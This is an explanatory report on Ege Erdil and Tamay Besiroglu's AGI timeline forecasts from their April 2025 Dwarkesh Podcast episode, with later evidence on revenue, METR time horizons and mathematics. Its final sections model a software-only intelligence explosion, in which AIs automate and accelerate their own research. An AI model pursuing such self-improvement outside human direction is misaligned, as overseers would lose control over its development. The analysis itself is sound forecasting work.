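# "AGI is still 30 years away": Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu on the Dwarkesh Podcast, April 2025

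## The episode and the forecast of 2045

On 17 April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a three-hour conversation with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu under the title "AGI is still 30 years away". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a capable person can. Erdil and Besiroglu had spent years forecasting AI progress at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, and were now launching Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. They thought that AI able to replace remote workers was about two decades off, and they doubted that AI could set off runaway progress by improving its own software. Yet they also expected that once AI could do most work, the economy would grow by about 30% a year, compared with about 3% today.

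Patel discloses in the episode notes that he is an angel investor (an early private backer) in Mechanize, but he spent most of the first hour arguing against his guests. Shortly before, he had interviewed the writer Scott Alexander and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman within a few years. Patel presented the new episode as the opposing view.

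Besiroglu was researching economics as a graduate student at Cambridge when he met Erdil, then a computer science undergraduate in Ankara, on a chat server for the forecasting site Metaculus. He co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, according to Fortune, and later hired Erdil. Their move to Mechanize with a third Epoch researcher, Matthew Barnett, angered people who worry about AI risk, and one campaigner called Besiroglu a traitor. It is hard to tell how the company might bias their forecast, because they put automation twenty years away, and founders who sell it would be expected to promise it sooner.

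### What the two guests forecast

Patel asked when they expected a "drop-in remote worker". Erdil answered around 2045, and said he meant an AI able to do literally everything that people can do remotely. Besiroglu was a little more optimistic. He told Patel to cut five years or 20% from Erdil's timeline for the same strict definition, which gives 2040 or 2041. Neither gave 30 years as a forecast in the episode. Patel used the number in his next question, asking why it should take "another 30", and again in the title.

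In a conversation at Epoch earlier in 2025, Erdil and Barnett compared their expectations, and Erdil said that an AI able to do any job that can in principle be done remotely was about 30 years away. His earlier estimate of 40 years came from *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue that Oliver Habryka hosted in November 2023 between Erdil, Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Each gave a median, the date by which they thought it as likely as not that AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40, so roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063.

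Erdil's estimate of 40 years combined two possibilities. Kokotajlo and Cotra both used models that estimate how much compute (calculation, and the chips that supply it) AGI needs and when the world will have it. Erdil thought there was a 50% chance that such a model captured most of what mattered. He wrote that if he had fully believed it, he would have more or less agreed with Cotra. For the other 50%, he saw no clear path to AGI, so he assumed the kind of long wait he thought normal for a technology nobody has a concrete plan for.

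Erdil shortened his forecast from 40 years to 30 because AI companies' revenue was growing faster than he had expected. In 2023 he had guessed that the leading companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years' time. By early 2025 they looked likely to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and he told Barnett that he had learned more from this than from anything else, including the models' rapid progress in mathematics. Barnett asked why he didn't revise all the way at once if every revision went in the same direction. Erdil replied that he had not changed his mind often enough to suspect a bias.

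### Counting the missing abilities

Patel asked why the rest of the way to AGI should take decades when the field had gone in two years from ChatGPT to models that coded better than he did. Erdil answered that no existing trend line ends in full automation. Extrapolating the share of the economy that AI has automated so far, as the economist Robin Hanson likes to do, gives an estimate of centuries. Erdil did not believe that estimate either, and he and Besiroglu preferred to count abilities.

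Since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, developers had increased the compute behind the largest training runs by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). By Besiroglu's count, AI had gained about three big abilities in that time: complex games such as Go and Dota, then sophisticated language, then abstract reasoning along with coding and perhaps mathematics. He estimated the rate at roughly one ability every three years, or every three orders of magnitude. He thought that to do remote work, AI might still need coherence over very long tasks, agency (pursuing a goal through many steps and adapting to obstacles) and full multimodal understanding (handling images, sound and screens as a person does).

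If three abilities each require three orders of magnitude more compute, together they require nine, or a billion times more. Based on studies of energy supply and chip production, Besiroglu thought compute could grow by another three or four orders of magnitude, enough for one more ability, before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output.

At three years for each of the three abilities, the same count gives 2034. The gap between 2034 and 2045 rests on the claim that compute cannot keep growing about tenfold a year. Strictly, the count does not support 2045 either, because there is nobody to pay for five or six of the nine orders of magnitude of compute. Those would have to come from cheaper chips, a larger economy or better algorithms. Erdil offered the count only as "one way of thinking about this", which seems right, since three past abilities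 make a very small sample. One could also reasonably treat long coherence and agency as a single ability, which would reduce the nine orders to six.

Erdil expected a long list of missing abilities because he thought jobs were more complicated than they look from outside. Travel agents book flights, but he argued that booking takes up a small part of their time, so an AI that books flights does not replace them. In *You Better Mechanize*, a long and mostly hostile commentary on the episode, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that an AI that gets good at some of the remaining tasks probably gets good at the others too. He added that if AI does 90% of the work, one person can do the last 10% while nine lose their jobs. The first point challenges the count, which assumes that each missing ability needs a separate advance. The second is about employment and does not affect a forecast for *literally everything*.

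Mowshowitz also objected that developers are rapidly learning to get more out of the same compute, so the remaining three or four orders of magnitude will yield more progress. Besiroglu estimated in the episode that running a model of GPT-4's ability had become perhaps a hundred times cheaper in the roughly two years since the original GPT-4, though this estimate is for running a model, not training one. But algorithms were also improving during the years when each new ability took three orders of magnitude of raw compute, so those three orders already reflect such gains. Mowshowitz's objection therefore holds only if algorithms keep improving at least as fast as before while the growth of compute slows. Erdil and Besiroglu expected both to slow together, because they thought researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms.

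Patel also challenged the estimate of how much compute would be needed, using an idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. On this view, current models already have most of the intelligence they need, but developers hold them back by training them only on text or giving them only a few minutes' worth of context about a job. Removing such a restraint, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", should be much easier than creating a new ability. Patel said that turning a raw language model into a competent chatbot took about 1% more compute, and that the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that produced reasoning models was also a small fraction of the total. He asked why getting models to use a computer for long stretches should take more.

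Besiroglu replied that the 1% looks small only because so much had already been built. A team that set out to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips, tens of trillions of words and word-pieces of text, and ways to make the model run fast enough to train and sell. He said agency might look just as simple in three or five years and still have taken years of work on hardware, scale and method. Patel answered that there is now a trained base model to start from, whereas in 2015 there was nothing. Erdil replied that people had once felt the same about AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess, and that attempts to apply its method to mathematics had not worked very well.

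Besiroglu is right that the cost of the last step tells us little about the cost of the whole. But the forecast depends on how much of the groundwork for agency already existed in April 2025, which his point doesn't settle. If most of it did, Patel's 1% was a fair guide to what remained. Mowshowitz thought the 2015 comparison supported Patel, since a problem that had looked impossible was solved quickly once the tools existed.

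### The forecast from revenue

Nine days after the episode, Erdil (2025) reached the same twenty-year estimate by a different method in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He wanted a trend that tracks economic value, and chose the revenue of NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, because it publishes accounts every quarter and sells to nearly everyone in the industry.

Erdil then needed an endpoint for his projection of NVIDIA's revenue. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion. He cut this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would pass $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

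He did not expect it to. Since early 2023, annualized revenue had grown linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to get there. He thought that too pessimistic and drew a curve between the two, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year through the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. He put the chance of fully automating remote work within ten years at around 30%.

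A second calculation in the essay compares chips with human brains. Erdil assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, in twenty years they would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined. Erdil took this as a natural point for AI work to overtake human work. This threshold is higher than his assumption requires, since remote workers are only a small part of humanity.

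NVIDIA's accounts now cover a year and a half of the forecast. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion, against $96.2 billion in the previous quarter and $57.0 billion a year earlier. Annualized, the latest figure is $463 billion. Over the year, annualized revenue rose by an average of $59 billion a quarter, about three times as fast as Erdil's straight line. The slowdown had not arrived, although the company's outlook may be a sign of one. NVIDIA expects about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), a rise of 12% after one of 20%.

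Growing from $463 billion to $20 trillion means increasing 43-fold, or doubling nearly five and a half times. How long that takes depends almost entirely on assumptions about growth.

| Assumption from October 2026 | Revenue reaches $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|
| Revenue doubles every year, as in the past year | early 2032 |
| The next doubling takes a year, and growth then falls 10% with each doubling | late 2033 |
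| The same, but growth falls 30% with each doubling, as Erdil assumed | about 2041 |
| Revenue rises by the same dollar amount each year as in the past year | about 2110 |

Erdil granted that the date depends on the exact figure of 30%, but he wrote that any allowance for a slowdown would still lead to a wait of several decades. This seems inconsistent with the arithmetic. A loss of 10% per doubling adds less than two years, and even from his starting point in April 2025, with seven yearly doublings to go, it would have given a date about ten years away. The forecast of the 2040s therefore requires a sharp slowdown. The dotcom bust is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but it is a single case, and so far NVIDIA has kept close to the fast projection that he thought unrealistic.

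NVIDIA's sales may also be a flawed measure. Its customers buy chips because they expect AI to earn money later, so its sales can run well ahead of the work AI does. AI companies' revenue is closer to what Erdil wanted to measure. Asked in the episode what would change his mind, Besiroglu mentioned OpenAI earning a great deal more. Patel suggested $100 billion. Besiroglu gave that a chance of perhaps 40%, without naming a date, and said it would not change his mind much, but $500 billion would. Erdil added that people spend trillions on oil, and nobody concludes that oil is about to transform the world economy.

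Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The combined figure does not meet the condition that Patel and Besiroglu discussed, because they were talking about OpenAI alone. In October OpenAI was $20 billion below its earlier projections, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Anthropic alone was at around $65 billion in September. Besiroglu's $500 billion is still five times the July total, but his 40% for $100 billion now looks low, given how close Anthropic had come within a year and a half.

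### How the forecasts have moved since

Erdil has since brought his date forward. He returned to the podcast in November 2026 to debate Kokotajlo, and Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040. Patel does not specify in his summary whether this still means only remote work. If it also includes physical work, the change is larger than five years.

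| When Erdil gave it | Median | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | about 2063 | 99% of jobs then fully remote |
| Early 2025 | about 2055 | any job that can be done remotely |
| April 2025 | 2045 | literally all remote work |
| November 2026 | 2040 | "full automation" |

The definitions differ a little, which may explain some of the drop within 2025, but the date has come closer every time. Barnett's question is now harder to dismiss than when he asked it. A forecaster who can guess the direction of the next revision should make that revision now. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), a comparison of published forecasts, applies that principle to the whole field. Every forecaster it covers who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer.

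FutureSearch names Besiroglu as an exception to the general shortening of timelines between 2023 and 2025. The trade outlet Outsource Accelerator reported in 2025 that he and Erdil expected full automation to take 20 to 30 years, while Barnett expected 10 to 20. No revised date from Besiroglu in 2026 was found. Mechanize's site lists a selection of its essays, on subjects such as training environments and medical progress, but none of the titles concerns timelines.

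Forecasters with shorter timelines also changed their dates, sometimes moving further from Erdil's. Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved theirs later during 2025. In March 2026, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the predictions about software engineering she had made for the year in January were much too conservative. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, considered revenue as one way of dating the automation of coding. This brought their method somewhat closer to Erdil's, though they preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines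 Update*, all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI progress.

So Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree widely, but less than in 2023, when their medians differed by 36 years. In the November debate, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil also expects AIs to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, by 2027. In April 2025, Besiroglu had said that he would change his mind substantially if an AI finished an unfamiliar Steam game, because doing so takes the kind of sustained, adaptable action that he and Erdil thought AI lacked.

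## Why acting over long periods was expected to be harder than reasoning

Besiroglu's Steam test follows from a view about which abilities machines acquire late. He and Erdil based that view on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Computers could multiply hundred-digit numbers before they could do almost anything else. Erdil pointed out to Patel that in April 2025 nobody could ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to pick up a cup.

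Besiroglu explained the pattern by evolution. Advanced language is perhaps 100,000 years old. Chess and mathematics are far newer and did little for anyone's survival, so evolution has hardly optimised people for them. People are therefore bad at both by any absolute standard, and machines overtake them there first. This also makes test scores a weaker guide to an AI's other abilities than to a person's. Someone who wins programming contests is usually a good engineer too, but Besiroglu thought the two skills were less closely correlated in AI. OpenAI's o3-mini seemed to be the best model at contest problems, yet other models were more useful for writing actual code.

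Erdil's example was an experiment in which Claude played *Pokémon Red*. Claude could probably have given decent directions to a player stuck in Mount Moon, a cave early in the game, because the internet is full of guides. But when Claude played, it spent 48 hours in the cave. Patel said the model only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, and Erdil asked whether that was easy.

They had the same disagreement about office work. Erdil expected AI to be able to book flights by the end of 2025, but not to replace travel agents. Patel replied that everything else people do on a computer is made of similar pieces. Erdil said that you could also describe all human activity as moving parts of the body, and that the difficulty is in combining the movements. Mowshowitz had o3, another OpenAI model, split the travel agent's job into six parts, and judged that AI could do most of them by 2026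 if someone chose to build it. He thought people might still be needed to negotiate with hotel staff who would rather deal with a person.

Mowshowitz also suspects that the paradox comes largely from what people notice, since nobody remarks when a task that looks easy turns out to be easy. A few surprising examples can't rule that out. The evolutionary explanation does at least predict that AI's sight should lag behind its mathematics.

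### Whether planning is old or new

Patel used the paradox to argue against his guests. He said that an animal won't book a flight either, and that people differ from animals because they can make a plan and carry it out in surroundings that evolution never prepared them for. If so, long-term planning is a recent ability, like chess, and machines should learn it soon.

Erdil replied that animals have many of the abilities a worker needs, including fine control of movement and, he thought, the pursuit of long-term goals. An AI with those abilities might already be AGI. He attributed people's advantage over animals to culture and language, which let them learn from what others have worked out, while animals have to learn almost entirely from raw experience.

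Patel objected that evolution had given the lion its goals, and that a lion moved to the Sahara would not start hunting lizards. Erdil answered that the genome has little room for such instructions, and that a person without the relevant training would do only slightly better there than the lion. He thought the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whom Patel had recently interviewed, would agree.

Mowshowitz found the claim about people absurd. He added that if culture does explain the human advantage, AIs are in a better position than people, because they have few of the limits on memory, time and communication that culture helps people get around.

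That is a good reply for written knowledge, but written culture contains much less about how people act from hour to hour, and Erdil had said earlier in the conversation that many human skills lack good training data. "Agency" can also mean either a lion's hunt or a six-month project, and the first ability is far older than the second. The paradox therefore gives no clear forecast for agency, and measurements are a better guide.

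### From one hour to a working week

Patel's main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and uses the results to work out how success falls as tasks get longer, which gives each model a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

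In early spring 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) puts the horizon of o3, which OpenAI released the day before the episode, at around 110 minutes. Patel said horizons were doubling every seven months, so by 2030 AI might do tasks that take a person a month or a year.

A working month is about 167 hours. Reaching that from one hour takes 7.4 doublings, or 52 months at seven months each, which gives mid-2029. A working year takes eleven doublings, which gives 2031, slightly later than Patel suggested.

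Progress has been much faster than that. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives new measurements on much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The seven-month trend would not have reached a working week until spring 2028.

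| Starting point | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour in spring 2025 | 7 months, the rate Patel used | mid-2029 |
| 1 hour in spring 2025 | 4 months, METR's faster estimate for 2024 | autumn 2027 |
| 40 hours in September 2026 | 3.6 months, the latest rate | spring 2027 |

Even people who expected fast progress were surprised. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. A few weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it.

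The individual figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because few of the tasks were hard enough to challenge it. Long tasks are also expensive to time. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The rate of growth looks more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to include the uncertainty in human times. Plausible errors in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but they changed the doubling time by at most 10%.

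However, multiplying a task's human time by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have exaggerated the trend in 2024, when horizons were mostly in that 2-to-30-minute range. It can't explain the growth since the episode, which started from about an hour.

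### Work that is hard to check

Erdil did not dispute METR's trend, but he objected that METR needs tasks that are compact, self-contained and easy to score, and real research is seldom like that. In one task, the goal is to get the lowest possible error on a given dataset. In another, it is to repair a model whose internal numbers someone has scrambled. A person who can do these things is probably a good researcher, but Erdil thought an AI might do them and still lack many skills that any person has.

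Later evidence supports the distinction. In early 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. On these tasks, the AI recovers from its mistakes by writing tests and revising its program until it passes them. In two trials, AIs completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work almost alone. On a hard problem in AI research, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them. This kind of judgment was improving much more slowly than general ability.

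In the same post, the gap in the other direction was small, with horizons two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' work than on METR's tasks. By autumn the gap seems to have widened. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on its own researchers' use of agents. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. This puts the 50% horizon at around two or three hours, less than a tenth of METR's working week. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

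The failures don't all involve judgment, either. Udinmwen (2026) breaks the same data down by type of task in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A programming task inside a large company can evidently be much harder than one in a test.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have been badly misled. He compares a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability with horizons of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's figures and 9 minutes from Google's. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which was converted from scores on a different index of AI ability and applies to the best models available at the time. When Naam compares the same models, the gap for OpenAI shrinks from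 133 times to 33 times. His case that the companies' figures imply shorter horizons is convincing, but his estimate of the gap is much less so.

METR now tests models' judgment directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But their judgment is improving too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

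### Unfamiliar games

Patel had suggested *StarCraft*, a strategy game that AI had already mastered, as an example of agency. Erdil thought the example was too narrow, because developers had built a system for that one game. He wanted to see a model take a new game from Steam and learn it by playing, as most people can.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* only about two weeks after the episode, with the help of software that described the map to it in text. This is not much evidence for or against Erdil's point, since guides to that game are in the training data too.

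A closer substitute is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is strong evidence that models can learn unfamiliar rules by acting. But these games are short and turn-based, while many Steam games run in real time and take dozens of hours. In 2025, Mowshowitz thought AI was not far from playing an unseen turn-based game but might need longer for real-time ones.

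Besiroglu's test requires a model to finish one arbitrary game released after the model's training data ends, and it is unclear whether any model has done this. Erdil's forecast for 2027 is harder to meet because it covers every game on Steam.

### Proofs and concepts

The guests also judged models' reasoning by whether it had produced new ideas in mathematics. Erdil said that models solve mathematics problems largely by knowing so much, including obscure theorems from the 1800s, and that he had never seen one produce a concept of even slight interest to a mathematician. Even a small connection between two fields would have satisfied him. Patel pointed out that reasoning models had existed for only six months. Besiroglu thought that was long enough, since they had written more mathematics in that time than any person could. Patel also relayed Scott Alexander's suggestion that nobody had trained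 models to look for such connections, and that doing so might not take much extra compute.

AI has since become far better at solving problems. Latent.Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with many of the proofs also in a formal version that a computer can check. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

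Besiroglu complained that models could solve a problem once someone had isolated it from its context, but could not tell which directions were worth pursuing. FrontierMath doesn't test the ability to choose a direction, because people choose its problems.

The October manuscripts are more directly relevant to Erdil's lower standard, a small connection between two fields. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning with them, so mathematicians can judge whether the model combined ideas in an interesting way or mostly drew on what it already knew.

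### Learning on the job

After the episode, Patel moved some way towards his guests' view. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he argued that models lack continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. Employees are often not much use at first and become valuable by building up context and learning from mistakes, whereas a model starts each session with the same abilities it had in the last one. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong.

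In the episode, Patel treated missing context as something developers could easily supply. By June he thought supplying it could take years. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work, which is still well before Erdil's date of 2045.

Longer horizons don't answer this objection. METR advises people to think of its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need less. A model could therefore reach a horizon of a month without learning anything that lasts. Models can make up for some of this by keeping more of their work in view: Latent.Space found that GPT-6 Astra stayed coherent over billions of words and word-pieces in a single thread. But when Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2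 Astra, none met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

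## Whether AI could speed up its own research on a fixed supply of chips

An AI that falls short as a general employee might still be good enough at AI research. Patel argued that this could bring AGI much sooner than his guests expected, because AI could first automate only the work of making better AI, and the better systems could then take over the remaining jobs. In the extreme version, a software-only intelligence explosion (the speakers say "software-only singularity"), AIs improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays nearly fixed.

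The process would begin with AIs doing research on AI software. Many AIs could work in parallel to invent new designs, improve low-level code, build training environments and find better training procedures. They would find ways to run a model of the same ability on less compute, as developers did with GPT-4. A company could then run more AI researchers on the chips it already has, and more experiments, because each training run would use less compute. More researchers and more experiments would lead to better software, and the cycle would repeat. Patel added that the supply of compute would grow too, since he expected AI to have about ten times as much in 2027.

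Besiroglu thought the logic seemed fine, but that improvements might get harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows, and that extra researchers might not help much without extra compute for experiments.

### Returns to research effort

Economists often describe how research gets harder with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

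growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research at a given moment, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as the software improves. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β.

Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But the remaining improvements are harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, which means that r is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that efficiency would then, in theory, become infinite in a finite time. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows down.

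Under Erdil and Besiroglu's central figures for computer vision, a λ of 1.41 and a β of 0.985, the growth rate of efficiency rises by about a third with each doubling, so each doubling takes about three-quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take only about four times as long as the first. If the first took nine months, the average for computer vision from 2012 to 2022, efficiency in the equation would reach infinity in about three years.

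| Kind of software | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which solve logic puzzles | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Most of the estimates are above 1, but Epoch AI gives the most weight to the one for chess, which is below 1. The estimate for Stockfish, the chess engine, is based on 255 data points on efficiency, while each of the other four is based on only one, an average rate of improvement over several years.

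The higher figures are doubtful for another reason. A quick way to estimate r is to divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. For Stockfish, this gives 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. For computer vision, it gives 1.45, almost exactly the figure in the table, because the careful method can correct little with a single data point. If the shortcut overestimates r for computer vision by the same factor as for Stockfish, the true value is about 0.5.

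The estimates also don't separate the effect of researchers' thinking from the effect of compute. Erdil and colleagues measured effort on Stockfish by the number of tests its developers ran, and tests take compute. In the other fields they counted the people who published papers, so any progress that came from having more compute is attributed to the researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also measures effort by the number of researchers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds a substantial chance that r is above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but describes the data as weak and calls for targeted experiments. Besiroglu's description of the evidence as "a bit ambiguous" seems fair.

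### When chips limit what more researchers can do

Erdil and Besiroglu put more weight on experiments. They think research effort and compute are complementary inputs, meaning that adding much more of one while the other is fixed soon stops helping. The usual formula for this has a number, the elasticity of substitution σ, for how easily one input replaces the other. If both inputs have equal weight, it is:

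research output = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute for research and L is research effort. Both start at 1, so output does too. Suppose AI then multiplies research effort by 1,000 while compute stays the same. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of K × L, so it rises about 32-fold. At 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0005), or just under 2.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 1,000 times the effort | Output with unlimited effort |
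|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | unlimited |
| 1 | 32 | unlimited |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | just under 2 | 2 |

Any elasticity below 1 limits output, but the limit can be high. At 0.8, research could still become many times faster before the shortage of chips stopped it from accelerating further. Erdil raised this issue in the episode when he asked by how many orders of magnitude software can improve before compute holds it back.

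Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine this formula with the returns to research. If the elasticity is above 1, r only has to be above 1 for an explosion. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, r has to be above 2, and only the SAT solver estimate in the first table is that high. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

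They also raise a problem for Patel's claim that better software lets experiments use less compute. This is true for an experiment of a given size, but if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the newest model, better software doesn't let them run more of these, because it makes the newest model more powerful by the same factor. Erdil similarly argues in his essay on timelines that many important software innovations work only at large scale, so researchers can't find them with small experiments.

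### Whether compute drives software progress

Besiroglu gave Patel several signs that software progress depends on compute. Traditional software has become about 30% more efficient each year, roughly in line with hardware. AI software began to improve faster during the deep learning era, just as developers started using much more compute. New methods come more often from companies with many chips than from universities. Many of these methods also make better use of chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, lets chips do more of the work in parallel. FlashAttention speeds up one of the transformer's main calculations, and DeepMind's Chinchilla research showed how to divide compute between model size and training data.

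Patel replied that compute and software could have improved together without one causing the other. This objection is serious because money and talented people came into AI during the same years, and companies with many chips can also hire the best researchers. The examples of methods don't settle the question either, because people who want to use chips efficiently will study how to do so whether or not the research itself takes many chips.

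Patel's counterexample was OpenAI, which had much less compute than Google DeepMind at first and still overtook it. Erdil answered that when two inputs are complementary, either can be the one in short supply. A badly run company can waste its chips, and a better-run rival with fewer can pass it. This does fit his view, but it also shows that the view is hard to test by comparing companies.

Patel also suggested asking the researchers. One, who Patel guessed earned tens of millions of dollars a year, had told him that AI saved four to eight hours a week in familiar areas and 24 to 36 in unfamiliar ones, without any extra compute. Erdil doubted such claims because he saw no matching acceleration in the data. Besiroglu thought researchers tend to exaggerate the role of ideas, and sometimes add an elegant theory after the fact to impress reviewers.

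Patel then asked whether any country in history had needed to increase production while one input was fixed, such as building bombers without enough aluminium. Erdil thought materials were a poor comparison, because a manufacturer can use a worse metal and accept higher fuel costs. He preferred the example of an army with excellent leaders but only 100 soldiers.

### A thirtieth of the compute

The most specific evidence in the conversation was an informal survey by Kokotajlo. Patel said Kokotajlo asked human AI researchers how much they would slow down with a thirtieth of their compute. He chose that fraction because AIs doing research might work 30 times faster than people, which would leave them a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their work. The human researchers said they would still make about a third of their usual progress.

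If progress rises with a fixed power of compute, that power is ln 3 ÷ ln 30, or about 0.32. Researchers who work 30 times faster on the same chips would then make 30 × ⅓ = 10 times as much progress. An explosion would require r to be above about 1.5 if the elasticity is 1, progress is proportional to research output, and compute has a weight of about a third. The estimate of r for computer vision is just below that, and the one for reinforcement learning is just above.

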